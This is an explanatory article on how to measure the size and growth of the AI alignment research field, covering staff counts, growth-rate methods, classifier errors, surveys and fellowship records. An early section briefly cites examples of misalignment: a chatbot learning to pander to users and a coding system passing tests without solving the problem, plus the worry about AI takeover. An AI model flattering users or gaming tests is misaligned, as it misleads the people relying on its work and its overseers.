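# Measuring the size and growth of the AI alignment research field

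## What it means to measure the alignment research field

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, especially as the systems become more capable than the people overseeing them. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, trace the worry behind it to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 about thinking machines taking control. The phrase "AI alignment" dates from around 2016. Companies, universities, non-profit organisations and government institutes now do research under that name. Estimates of the field's size and growth depend heavily on what people count and how they count it.

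### Alignment, safety and capabilities

Developers train a modern AI system towards a measurable target rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and the target often doesn't quite match what they want. A chatbot trained to give answers users approve of may learn to pander to them, and a coding system rewarded for passing tests may find a way to pass them without solving the problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) gives both as examples of this mismatch. It also notes that a common definition of alignment covers an AI's goals and values as well as its behaviour. But scientists mostly do not know what goals or values today's systems have, if any, so in practice researchers work on behaviour.

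According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), the intentions an AI system should be aligned with can be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on context. Jha and colleagues argue that the word "alignment" covers aims that can conflict. Some researchers call a system aligned if it reliably does the task it receives. Others call it aligned if its wide use doesn't make society worse, for instance by spreading bias. The people who first used the term were mostly thinking of very capable future systems that might pursue their own goals and take over. A model that makes fewer factual mistakes is more reliable, but someone worried about takeover may see it only as a more competent opponent. A search for the word "alignment" therefore misses work from before the word became common and picks up a good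 deal of later work with a different purpose.

Alignment research is part of a wider category, AI safety research. A model that does exactly what its user wants is still dangerous if the user wants a weapon, so safety research also covers preventing misuse. It also includes robustness, meaning that a system keeps behaving properly on unfamiliar or hostile inputs, and evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Companies also do product safety work, such as content filtering and misuse monitoring, to keep a product from causing harm or embarrassment now. Some definitions are broader still. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology lists ten topics that ordinarily count as AI safety research. Alignment with human values and intentions is one of them, alongside topics such as explainability and undesired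 bias. The list excludes most public policy research and most work on privacy-preserving machine learning. ETO chose a broad definition on purpose and asks readers to treat its numbers as estimates. Readers can infer little about the number of alignment papers from a count of safety papers that uses such a broad definition.

Alignment research is usually contrasted with capabilities research, whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more. Soares (2016), in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, describes capabilities research as work to make computers more intelligent, in the sense of solving a wider range of problems more effectively. The same piece of research can do both. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge which of a model's answers are better and developers train the model towards the preferred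 kind. Ngo (2024), in *Defining alignment research*, points out that RLHF makes language models more obedient and also better at carrying out tasks coherently. Researchers still dispute how to classify such work. Ngo puts most machine-learning research in a third category, applications research, because it improves performance in a narrow domain and is unlikely to generalise far.

### Why people want the numbers

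One reason to measure the field is to see how neglected it is. If few people work on an important problem, an extra researcher or dollar probably achieves more there than in a crowded field. But in *Alignment and capabilities*, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their money and careers) wondered whether alignment really is more neglected than capabilities, since AI companies want aligned systems for their usefulness.

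Funders have a related interest. Singapore's government convened the meeting behind the *Singapore Consensus* to drive investment in safety research, so that that research keeps pace with capabilities. Checking whether it does requires estimates of how fast both are growing.

People also use these numbers to argue about whether competition among AI companies helps or hurts alignment. Companies may cut safety work to move faster, which Bengio and colleagues call a race to the bottom, or they may hire more alignment researchers because customers pay for models that follow instructions.

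### People, papers, money and computing power

The alignment research field can be measured by its inputs, such as researchers, money and computing power, or by its outputs, such as papers. Economists face the same choice when they measure any kind of research. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the latest edition of a standard guide first drawn up in 1963, relies mainly on inputs because outputs are hard to identify and measure. Results may take years to appear, and may appear outside the organisation that did the research.

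A count of people is a proxy for skilled effort. It can mean heads, or it can mean full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person's full-time work for a year. The OECD's formula, put into words, is

$$\text{FTE} = \text{full-time researchers} + \frac{\text{research hours worked by everyone else}}{\text{hours in one full-time year}}$$

Suppose a laboratory has four full-time alignment researchers and six engineers who each spend 400 hours of a 1,600-hour year on alignment. Its headcount is 10, and its full-time equivalent (FTE) count is 4 + 2,400/1,600, or 5.5. Both figures are correct, though neither measures how good the researchers are. They differ most where people split their time, as professors and company engineers often do.

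Money is a proxy for priority, since it shows what someone was willing to give up for the work. It also allows comparison between different kinds of groups, such as one that does theory and one that runs large experiments. However, funders and the organisations that do the research record money differently. If a foundation awards $3 million in 2026 for a three-year project, its own records show $3 million in 2026, while the laboratory's may show $1 million in each of three years. Adding the two together counts the same dollars twice. The OECD recommends collecting figures from the organisations that do the research and using funders' figures as a complement.

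Computing power, or compute, matters because much alignment research consists of training and testing models. The relevant total is usually research compute, which a company uses to develop models rather than serve customers. At a frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable general AI models), the portion of research compute that goes to safety is a proxy for how much experimenting safety researchers can do and how well they compete with colleagues for chips. This portion is a poor guide to theoretical work, which may need almost no compute.

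The number of papers is a loose proxy for new knowledge. A paper that opens up a subfield counts the same as one that nobody reads, and research that a company keeps private isn't counted at all. But papers are practical to count because they are public and dated, and anyone can repeat the count.

### Levels, shares, stocks and flows

A level is an amount, such as 200 researchers, and a share is that amount as a percentage of some total. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose there are 100 alignment researchers among 10,000 AI researchers, and some years later there are 200 among 40,000. The number of alignment researchers has doubled, but their share has fallen from 1% to 0.5%. The level matters for judging whether there are enough people to pursue the promising ideas, and the share matters for judging whether alignment is keeping up with the rest of AI.

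A safety share (safety work as a percentage of all staff, all papers or all research compute) also depends on the total chosen, and means little unless the writer states that total. Ngo considers some well-known ratios of alignment researchers to capabilities researchers very misleading, because so much machine-learning work is applications research. In the invented example, if only 4,000 of the 40,000 people work on general capabilities, there are 20 capabilities researchers for each alignment researcher. Counting all 40,000 as capabilities researchers would give about 200.

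People also mix up stocks and flows. The stock of researchers is everyone working in the field at a given moment. The flow is the number who join or leave over a year. If a field starts with 200 researchers, gains 60 and loses 20, it ends the year with 240 and has grown by 20%. With the same gains and losses the next year, it reaches 280, growth of about 17%. The growth rate has fallen even though recruitment is unchanged and the stock is still rising. A staff directory measures the stock, while a training programme's list of graduates measures only part of the inflow and cannot show how large the field has become without a figure for people leaving.

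Confusing stocks with flows tends to make paper output look like it is growing faster than it is. The number of papers published each year is a flow, while the running total is a stock that can never shrink. If a field publishes exactly 100 papers every year, its running total doubles in the second year even though its annual output hasn't grown.

### Growth rates

The simplest annual growth rate uses only the first and last figures:

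$$\text{annual growth} = \left(\frac{\text{end}}{\text{start}}\right)^{1/\text{years}} - 1$$

A field that goes from 100 researchers to 200 in three years has grown about 26% a year (2^(1/3) − 1). Dividing the total growth of 100% by three gives 33%, which is too high because growth compounds. The World Bank's *Methodologies* page calls the 26% figure a geometric growth rate and warns that this kind of rate doesn't account for the years in between.

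The alternative is to fit an exponential curve to every year's figure. This means taking the natural logarithm of each figure and fitting to the results the straight line with the smallest total of squared errors. If the line's slope is *b*, the annual growth rate is e^*b* − 1. UNCTAD's *Calculation methods*, the notes to a United Nations handbook of trade statistics, gives this formula.

Suppose five yearly counts are 100, 110, 120, 130 and 240. The endpoint formula gives growth of 24.5% a year, and the fitted curve gives 21.1%. Neither rate is close to the growth in any single interval. The count grew by 8% to 10% in each of the first three intervals and by 85% in the last. The World Bank notes that fitted rates are averages over the whole period and need not match the growth between any two years. If the final count was a mistake and should have been 140, both methods give 8.8%. Fitting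 a curve reduces the effect of an odd first or last year, but not by much when there are only five points, and series on alignment research tend to be short.

A field's doubling time in years is ln 2 divided by ln(1 + annual growth rate). At 25% a year, a field doubles in a little over three years.

### Errors in automatic counts

Nobody can read every AI paper, so large publication counts rely on a classifier, a program (now often a language model) that sorts items into categories. Companies can also use classifiers to sort their computing jobs. A false positive is an item the classifier wrongly includes in a category, and a false negative is one it wrongly leaves out.

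When a category is rare, even a small classification error rate can greatly distort its measured size. If 1,000 of 100,000 AI papers are about alignment, a classifier that mislabels 2% of the alignment papers and 2% of the others will count 2,960 alignment papers, almost three times the true number.

| | Classifier says alignment | Classifier says other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really alignment | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
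| Really something else | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,960 | 97,040 | 100,000 |

The classifier is right 98% of the time, but its count is almost three times too high because only a third of the papers it flags are about alignment. Statisticians call that fraction precision. To reach 90% precision here, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 109 of the 99,000 papers on other topics, an error rate near 0.1%.

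The error in the classifier's count can change over time, so the trend can be wrong as well as the level. If the true number of alignment papers doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 while the total number of AI papers stays at 100,000, the count rises only 32%, from 2,960 to 3,920. If the number of alignment papers stays at 1,000 while the total doubles to 200,000, the count rises 68%, from 2,960 to 4,960.

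Anyone who knows the error rates can correct for them. With *F* papers flagged out of *N*, a false positive rate *p* and a false negative rate *q*, the true number of alignment papers is (*F* − *pN*)/(1 − *p* − *q*), which for the table gives (2,960 − 2,000)/0.96 = 1,000. But a small error in the assumed rates can change the result a lot. If the false positive rate is assumed to be 1.5% when it is really 2%, the formula gives about 1,500.

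Measuring a classifier's error rates requires people to read papers. For ETO's classifier, staff first labelled a set of articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules, many of them based on keywords, and kept those with a precision of at least 74% on test articles, which means up to about a quarter of the articles a rule picked out could be wrong. Together, the rules labelled a much larger set of articles, and ETO trained the final classifier on those labels. The 74% floor applied only to individual rules, and ETO evaluated the finished classifier separately. False positives are fairly easy to check for, since a person can read a sample of the flagged papers. False negatives are much harder to find because, in the table, only about one in every 4,850 unflagged papers is a missed alignment paper.

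## Counts of staff at AI safety organisations

The most direct way to count the people in the field is to list the organisations that employ them, estimate how many people at each one work in the field, and add up the estimates. Stephen McAleese, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, did this in 2022 and 2025, and other estimates of the field's size draw on his counts. Both counts cover AI safety research rather than alignment research alone.

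### Estimates up to early 2023

Earlier figures were mostly rough guesses. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* quotes a 2017 estimate by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, of fewer than 100 people worldwide. McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, collected several more estimates. The news site Vox gave about 50 full-time technical researchers for 2020, and a presentation gave fewer than 100 for 2021. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that there were about ten groups of ten researchers each in 2022, up from about 30 people in 2017. One forum post from 2022 gave about 150, and another gave 100 to 200. These figures can't be combined to give a growth rate, because estimates for a single year differ by a factor of two.

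McAleese's 2022 post replaced earlier guesses with a list of organisations and an estimate of the number of researchers at each. It treats "AI safety" and "AI alignment" as synonyms, meaning work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI (the risk that it causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). McAleese preferred to count researchers named on an organisation's web page. The other sources, in descending order of reliability, were people who worked there, the names on its publications and posts, and LinkedIn's staff figures. Each entry has a best guess, a lower and an upper bound, and a confidence rating. The best guess for DeepMind and for OpenAI is 20 researchers each. For Anthropic it is 15, with bounds of 5 and 40 and a confidence rating of "low".

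The largest entry on the list is "Other", with 80 people. An early version had an entry for authors on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, but a reader pointed out that many of them worked at organisations already on the list. McAleese then went through six months of authors by hand and kept only those who didn't work at a listed organisation, including independent researchers, graduate students and people on training programmes.

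The entries add up to 277 technical researchers and 86 non-technical ones, who work on governance, policy and research about the field itself. McAleese rounded these to 300 and 100. The 2022 post also gives a range of 99 to 558 for the technical total, which are the sums of the lower bounds and of the upper bounds. That range is too wide if the errors in the guesses are independent, since they would partly cancel out. It makes more sense if the guesses are all too high or all too low, as they might be if McAleese's idea of who counts was too broad or too narrow.

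A few months later, Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, written for 80,000 Hours, combined three estimates of the number of technical FTEs. The first, 196, came from AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field. The second, 580, came from adapting a method by Gavin Leech that allows for relevant academic work. The third, 267, came from McAleese's list with small changes. Hilton took the geometric mean of the three, about 310, and did the same for governance and strategy. The overall estimate was about 400 people, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000.

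Hilton's estimate includes McAleese's, so it is not an independent check on it. The spread between the three methods is more informative. The method that made the most allowance for academics gave a figure two to three times as high as the others. 80,000 Hours had previously published a figure of 300, and Hilton warned readers that the rise to 400 reflected a better estimate, not a notable change in the number of researchers.

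### The 2025 count

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) repeated the exercise that September with a longer list of organisations. McAleese found them through Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and then visited their websites. When asked about the staff numbers, McAleese said they came from looking at team pages, LinkedIn and each organisation's output, and then making "an intuitive guess".

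The first version of the post counted 620 FTEs at 68 active technical organisations. A reader noticed that Apart Research, a group that organises AI safety research projects, was listed twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. McAleese called this a mistake and removed a row. The revised post lists Apart once, with 30 FTEs, and counts 604 FTEs at 67 active technical organisations. It also gives about 500 non-technical FTEs, for a combined total of roughly 1,100.

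The total of 604 includes more kinds of work than alignment. McAleese told a reader that the technical organisations work on alignment, AI security, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and that most of the people work on empirical topics such as jailbreaks and robustness. Readers can't separate out the alignment researchers using the table, because it puts each organisation in a single category. For example, all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs are listed under interpretability.

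### How fast the count grew

Going from 300 technical FTEs to 620 in three years means growth of

$$\left(\frac{620}{300}\right)^{1/3} - 1 \approx 27\%$$

a year, or 26% with the revised 604. But McAleese reports 21% for FTEs and 24% for the number of organisations. Those rates come from exponential curves fitted to yearly totals from 2010 to 2025.

Nobody counted staff in most of those years, so McAleese's 2025 post reconstructs the totals by assuming that every organisation has had its present size since it was founded. Google DeepMind is listed with 30 FTEs and a founding date of 2010, so it adds 30 to the total for every year from 2010 onwards. McAleese confirmed this after a reader who had been around in 2015 questioned the total of about 50 for that year. The reader would have guessed 30 at most, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high.

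Inflating the early totals makes growth look slower than it was and hides all hiring by existing organisations. McAleese's own estimates for Anthropic went from 15 in 2022 to 40 in 2025, but the reconstructed totals include 40 for every year since 2021. The totals can therefore grow only when a new organisation appears. Another reader thought the curve was starting to flatten in 2025, and McAleese answered that the year wasn't over and some of its new organisations were still to come. That is probably part of the explanation, but the curve could flatten even if older organisations were hiring rapidly, because the totals don't show that hiring.

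McAleese suggested it would be more realistic to assume that an organisation starts with one FTE and grows linearly, but noted that this would be wrong for organisations that expand quickly and then level off. The choice makes a large difference, as the table below shows. Both columns use McAleese's revised list. The first keeps each organisation at its listed size throughout, and the second has it grow to that size in equal yearly steps.

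| | Constant size | Equal yearly steps |
|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs, 2010 | 50 | 9 |
| 2015 | 56 | 24 |
| 2020 | 154 | 80 |
| 2022 | 386 | 185 |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 |
| Fitted growth, 2010–2025 | 21% a year | 31% a year |
| Endpoint growth, 2022–2025 | 16% a year | 48% a year |

The constant-size column reproduces McAleese's 21%. The 31% in the other column is fragile too, because it depends on a handful of people in the early years. The fitted rate falls to 24% if we assume that the two oldest organisations on the list, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, each had ten researchers throughout instead of building up to ten.

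For 2022 to 2025, the 26% annual growth between McAleese's two counts is a better guide than either column, because McAleese made each count at the time rather than estimating it in retrospect. But the two counts don't cover the same categories. The 2022 total of 300 includes 80 "Other" researchers. The 2025 list has no such entry, although it does include a training programme and a few individuals. Without "Other", the 2022 table has 197 people, and growth to 604 would be 45% a year. Part of the apparent growth, however, comes from a more thorough search, because the 2025 list includes many organisations that existed in 2022 but were missing from the first list. It dates 39 entries to 2022 or earlier, while the 2022 table named only 21 organisations.

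The eighteen organisations that appear in both tables had a combined 190 FTEs in 2022 and 210 in 2025, an increase of only about 3% a year. Of the other 394 FTEs in the 2025 total, 243 are at organisations that McAleese dates to 2023 or later. The remaining 150 or so are at older organisations that the 2022 table didn't name, or named differently. Some of these people were new to the field, some had probably been counted under "Other", and McAleese had presumably missed others. The growth rate depends on how many people fall into each group, which the tables don't show.

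The 2022 post put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, and the 2025 post put it above 100. One reader argued that if each new list turns up people who have been in the field for years, the current total is probably too low as well, by 50% to 100%. McAleese attributed the higher past totals to the longer list and the constant-size assumption. Only the longer list supports the reader's argument, because the constant-size assumption would have raised the 2016 figure even if the 2022 list had been complete.

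### The 28% growth rate and the forecast of 484

The 2022 post gives a growth rate of 28% a year for technical researchers. At that rate, 300 researchers would grow to about 630 in 2025, very close to what McAleese found. Yet McAleese wrote in 2025 that the old model had predicted only 484, about 20% too few.

McAleese's forecast of 484 researchers in 2025 was low because it started from a low base. The growth model used a separate, shorter table of 237 researchers rather than the count of 300. That table had 50 Alignment Forum authors instead of the 80 "Other" researchers, and it left out several organisations. McAleese assumed that each organisation had grown in a straight line from zero, and fitted an exponential curve to the totals since 2000. A curve that rises 28% a year and reaches 484 in 2025 passes through about 231 in 2022. The 28% rate was slightly above the 26% annual growth between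 the two headline counts, but their similarity is weaker support for the 28% than it may seem, because the list changed so much between the counts.

The forecast for organisations was much further off. McAleese's 2022 model predicted that their number would grow 14% a year and reach 40 by 2029, but the 2025 list already had 67. Much of that gap comes from the 2025 list's wider coverage.

The effect of changing the list of organisations is clearest for non-technical work. Going from 100 FTEs to 500 in three years would be growth of 71% a year. McAleese reports about 30%, based on a straight-line fit, but a straight line has no constant percentage growth rate. In the 2025 table, organisations that date from 2022 or earlier account for 294 non-technical FTEs, more than three times the 86 that McAleese counted in 2022. Some of the increase comes from the many organisations that weren't on the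 2022 list, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which both study the social effects of AI and began before 2019.

### Errors in individual entries

Six organisations account for 210 of the 604 technical FTEs, or 35%: the UK AI Security Institute, a government body (50), Anthropic (40), the evaluation group METR (31), Google DeepMind (30), Apart Research (30), and the interpretability company Goodfire (29).

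Several readers thought the company figures were too low, and one put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese explained that the count covers teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and conceded that it might underestimate fast-growing companies. It also misses employees who spend part of their time on safety. The table gives OpenAI only 15 FTEs, down from 20 in 2022. If the true figures for Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI were twice those in the table, the total would rise by 85, or 14%. That would not much change the picture of the field's overall size, but it would substantially affect an estimate of how much safety research happens inside companies.

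Staff counts can be uncertain even for a small, well-documented organisation such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. McAleese estimated that it had 25 researchers in 2022, revised from an initial 30, and 10 in 2025. A CHAI researcher called the 10 a major undercount and estimated 18 technical full-time equivalents (FTEs), but the revised 2025 table still lists 10. By McAleese's figures, CHAI shrank by 60% in three years. If the 2025 figure is 18, the fall is 28%, and it could be smaller still, since some readers in 2022 thought that many people on CHAI's website didn't do safety research.

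### People outside safety-branded organisations

The same CHAI researcher's more basic objection was that the post counts only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, although it is presented as a count of everyone working on AI safety. Plenty of safety research happens elsewhere, especially in universities. The post also overcounts somewhat, because not everyone at a safety organisation works on safety, but the researcher expected the undercounting to be larger.

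McAleese agreed that the total is a proxy. It excludes someone who identifies as a language-model researcher and splits their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. The CHAI researcher replied that the count also misses people who work on safety more or less full-time but don't use the label. Omitting the second group is the more serious problem, since each of them would add a whole FTE.

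It is hard to estimate how many academics these counts miss. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* models the work of academics in neighbouring areas and argues that it is at least of the same order of magnitude as the work that effective altruists support. The post expresses high confidence that the contribution is notable, but low confidence in its own numbers. The total from such a model depends heavily on what fraction of, say, robustness research the modeller treats as relevant to advanced AI. This is one reason Hilton got such a wide interval, 125 to 1,848 technical FTEs, when he adapted Leech's method.

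The technical list also has only one clear example of a Chinese group, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. The CHAI researcher pointed out that many others are missing, including some that do brand themselves as AI safety, and gave a Beijing institute as an example. McAleese invited readers to suggest additions. A list that one person builds from web searches tends to favour organisations their community already knows, and McAleese published these counts on forums with close ties to American and British safety groups.

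For non-technical work, some of the errors are overcounts. A staff member at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge wrote that its 25 FTEs cover a broad range of ethics, governance and humanities research, and that perhaps a quarter are relevant to the governance of transformative AI. That would be about six people. The same commenter expected similar overcounting at other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese explained that the figures already involve a guess at how much of each organisation works on safety, accepted that some guesses might be too high, and offered to lower the one for the Leverhulme Centre. Readers had made the same complaint in 2022, when one estimated that there were about 55 non-technical researchers and McAleese cut several entries in response.

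The technical count is more likely to be too low than too high, because the omissions readers found among academics, Chinese groups and company staff are larger than the few cases of double counting. The non-technical count could be wrong in either direction.

### Estimates since 2025

In May 2026, 80,000 Hours adopted a higher estimate without publishing a new list. Its article *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* starts from McAleese's figure of 1,100, which it says may be too low because it covers only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety. The article estimates that "a few thousand" people focus on the most important risks from AI that can match people at most cognitive work, but doesn't explain how it reached that figure. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, also from 80,000 Hours, estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment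 and control (methods for keeping AI systems in check even if they are misaligned). The two estimates may be compatible, since the larger one also covers risks such as the misuse of AI and the concentration of power.

Todd told a reader that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of predicting events), but that these were unpublished. From knowing the organisations, Todd was "pretty confident" that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, work on misalignment. This is an expert's judgement, and readers can't check it against a list in the way they checked McAleese's numbers.

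*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts the field by research agenda rather than by organisation. Its contributors went through every alignment preprint and Alignment Forum post of the year and spent about two hours on each entry. The review's website gives an estimated number of FTEs for each agenda. This approach can include academics in departments unrelated to AI safety if they publish on a recognised agenda. But it can't simply replace McAleese's count, because a researcher who works on several agendas would be counted several times in the total. The names listed also don't show who works on an agenda full-time. For example, the entry on applying interpretability to practical safety problems includes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic.

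## Surveys of researchers and records of training programmes

A list of organisations leaves out anyone who works elsewhere, but there is also data on individuals. A few groups have surveyed alignment researchers, and training programmes keep records of who applied, who got in and where they went next.

### Surveys of alignment researchers

In early 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, posted its *Survey for alignment researchers* on the forum LessWrong, promising donations to alignment organisations in return for answers. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that about 125 alignment researchers responded, virtually all of them through that post. Respondents gave their background, completed personality and moral-values scales, rated statements about alignment research, and predicted how other researchers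 would rate the same statements. They generally doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment, and generally rejected the idea that alignment and capabilities research are mutually exclusive.

The survey received 125 answers, but it can't show how many alignment researchers there were because nobody knows what fraction of them answered. The total would be 250 if half answered and 2,500 if one in twenty did. A larger sample would have the same problem, since 500 answers could come from 1,000 people or from 10,000. The survey sets only a minimum of 125, and only if everyone who answered was an alignment researcher.

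A survey can be used to estimate growth even when the size of the field is unknown, provided its sample is representative. Roughly 40% of AE Studio's respondents had been involved in alignment for two years or more. If nobody had left since then, the field would have grown two and a half times in two years, or 58% a year. If a fifth of the earlier researchers had left, the field would have started out larger and grown 41% a year. Both figures are probably too high, since most respondents were under 30 and newcomers may well be more willing than busy senior staff to answer a public call on a forum.

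*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (February 2026) covers a narrower group. Its 59 respondents attended that year's Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, and agreed to have their answers published. The organisers asked about the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 (the median answer was 25%), when AI will be able to do more than 90% of jobs, and where resources should go. Only 15% put technical AI safety research among the three sub-fields most in need of significantly more resources, which placed it tenth of fourteen.

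The summit had a guest list, so its organisers could calculate a response rate, but the guests were not a sample of the field. One commenter thought the group they came from represented perhaps 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. Another listed groups likely to be under-represented, including academic machine-learning researchers. A commenter also pointed to a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Anyone can list the researchers eligible for that survey from the venues' published papers, but no such list exists for alignment researchers.

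80,000 Hours has run a voluntary register for employers looking for staff, and called it a census of everyone interested in reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The register includes people who would like to work in the field as well as people who already do, and it has no population total.

### Applications and places on training programmes

The usual way into technical safety research is a fellowship, typically a few months of paid research under a mentor. The largest programme is MATS, which runs in Berkeley and London. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, according to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*. Of these, 1,059 reached the final stage, about 120 received offers, and 108 accepted, or 5% of applicants. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) cites estimated acceptance rates of 3% to 10% for selective full-time programmes, about 20% for part-time remote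 ones, and about 1.6% for Anthropic's fellowship, which drew more than 2,000 applications.

Applications to training programmes have grown much faster than the number of technical researchers, by any estimate. Kidd (2025) wrote in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* that applications to MATS were rising by 70% a year, and asked whether AI safety was growing at that rate. Applications to BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, were growing 4.7-fold a year.

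The answer to Kidd's question is almost certainly no. Applications measure how many people want to join, and one person can apply to several programmes. The number who join depends on how many places, supervisors and jobs are available. *New talent is coming to AI safety* is based on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. It describes one organisation that received 670 applications for a single post, but also reports that posts stayed open for months. Hiring managers also complained about AI-generated applications, which take little effort to send and would inflate the totals even if interest stayed the same.

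The number of training places is a better guide to the flow of new researchers. MATS trained more than 450 researchers in its first three and a half years, an average of about 130 a year. In 2026 it added an autumn programme, bringing it to three cohorts a year (MATS, 2026). If each cohort were the size of the summer one, MATS would train 324 fellows a year, two and a half times that average. That would be large growth, but only in one programme, and it could partly replace other routes into the field.

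A review of the published evidence on AI safety hiring, compiled in April 2026, estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships that year. This is hard to reconcile with McAleese's count of about 600 technical FTEs in September 2025. Even if only 2,000 fellows finished and 80% of them stayed, the technical field would more than triple in a year. Some fellowships are short or part-time, and some fellows already work in the field or have done another fellowship. The staff count is probably too low as well, but it would have to be several times too low to explain the gap alone.

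### How many fellows stay in the field

MATS reports that 80% of its alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* gives about the same figure for nine technical and governance fellowships combined, based on 647 profiles of current and former fellows. The post describes this result as directional, since the exercise was quick, used AI tools to extract the data, and relied on subjective judgements of who worked in AI safety. Current fellows would also push the figure up if they were counted as working in the field.

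The larger problem is that the profiles came from LinkedIn and include only people who mentioned their fellowship there. The search found 218 people from MATS, but MATS had 446 alumni by January 2026, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. If 80% of the 218 work in AI safety, as in the whole sample, the true share of MATS alumni who do could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the missing alumni do, to 90%, if all of them do. A commenter thought people who had left the field were probably less likely to list MATS, which would put the true share below 80%.

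MATS also surveyed its 446 alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses, or about 28%. The response rate can be calculated because the number of alumni is known, but MATS warns that the survey is heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni.

None of these sources gives the share of people who leave the field each year, which a growth calculation needs. A figure for all alumni combines people who finished three years ago with people who finished last spring. No one knows how many fellows would have entered the field without a fellowship.

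Adding up programme places overstates the number of new people, because some fellows do more than one fellowship or repeat the same one. In the LinkedIn sample, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship, and about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, according to a commenter's own figures.

The sample allows a rough check on the staff counts. If the search found fellows from the other programmes at the same rate as those from MATS, the nine programmes had about 1,320 current and former fellows (647 × 446/218). If 80% of them work in AI safety, that is about 1,060 people, nearly all of McAleese's estimate of 1,100 technical and non-technical FTEs. But many people in the field never did one of these fellowships. So the staff count is too low, the 80% is too high, or the post counted jobs that McAleese would have left out, and probably all three are true to some extent.

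### Google Scholar profiles

Researchers can list their interests as tags on their profiles on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic papers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* reports that McAleese counted 45 people with the tag "AI governance" in 2022 and over 300 in 2025. The number grew by about 88% a year, faster than McAleese's estimates of non-technical staff.

Adding a tag takes almost no effort, and nobody checks it. A law professor who has written about algorithms for a decade and adds "AI governance" in 2024 raises the count without doing any new work. Someone who moves to another subject has little reason to remove the tag. Policy staff who don't publish academic papers are unlikely to have a profile. The rise is good evidence that more academics want to be known for AI governance, but it probably overstates the growth in people working on it. It also doesn't directly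 measure growth in alignment research, since governance research deals mostly with laws and institutions.

### The estimates of several thousand people

The best-known higher estimate is a "few thousand" people. Qureshi (2026) gave it in *How artificial intelligence could create the world's biggest problems*, written for 80,000 Hours, without showing a calculation. 80,000 Hours uses the estimate to argue that the field is small, comparing it with the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity with 3,000 to 4,000 employees. The difference between 2,000 and 4,000 people hardly affects that argument, but it matters a great deal for measuring growth.

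A total of 3,000 would require 1,900 people beyond the 1,100 on McAleese's list. That is possible if the estimate includes university researchers and people working on misuse or the concentration of power. It could also depend on whether support staff count. In addition to the 400 people working directly on existential risk from AI, Hilton made a very uncertain guess that 800 were in complementary roles. Including them raises the total to 1,200, so a wider definition could account for a large part of any rise to "a few thousand".

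Todd's judgement that the number is in the thousands covers only misalignment, a narrower subject than Qureshi's. But the two figures come from people at or close to the same organisation, so their agreement adds little evidence.

The April 2026 review found no better total. It warned that the only available sources on the field's workforce were often outdated or unreliable. The latest headcount it considered high-quality was Hilton's, which was by then more than three years old. The review also relied heavily on material from MATS and a few other organisations. Kidd, who co-directs MATS, had also shared data on organisations with McAleese, so the staff counts and the training records are not fully independent. A total of a few thousand is plausible for AI safety as a whole, but for alignment research in the narrow sense, the evidence for thousands is mostly Todd's judgement.

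### Estimating the total from two incomplete lists

There is a standard way to estimate a hidden population when two incomplete lists of it exist. Biologists use it to count fish: they catch some, mark them, put them back, and later see what fraction of a second catch has marks. For researchers, suppose list A has *A* names, list B has *B* names, and *m* people are on both. If list B is a fair sample of the field, the fraction of its names that also appear on list A should equal the fraction of the whole field on list A. So *m*/*B* ≈ *A*/*N*, which gives

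$$N \approx \frac{A \times B}{m}$$

The estimate of 1,320 fellows above used this formula, with MATS's alumni as one list and the LinkedIn profiles as the other.

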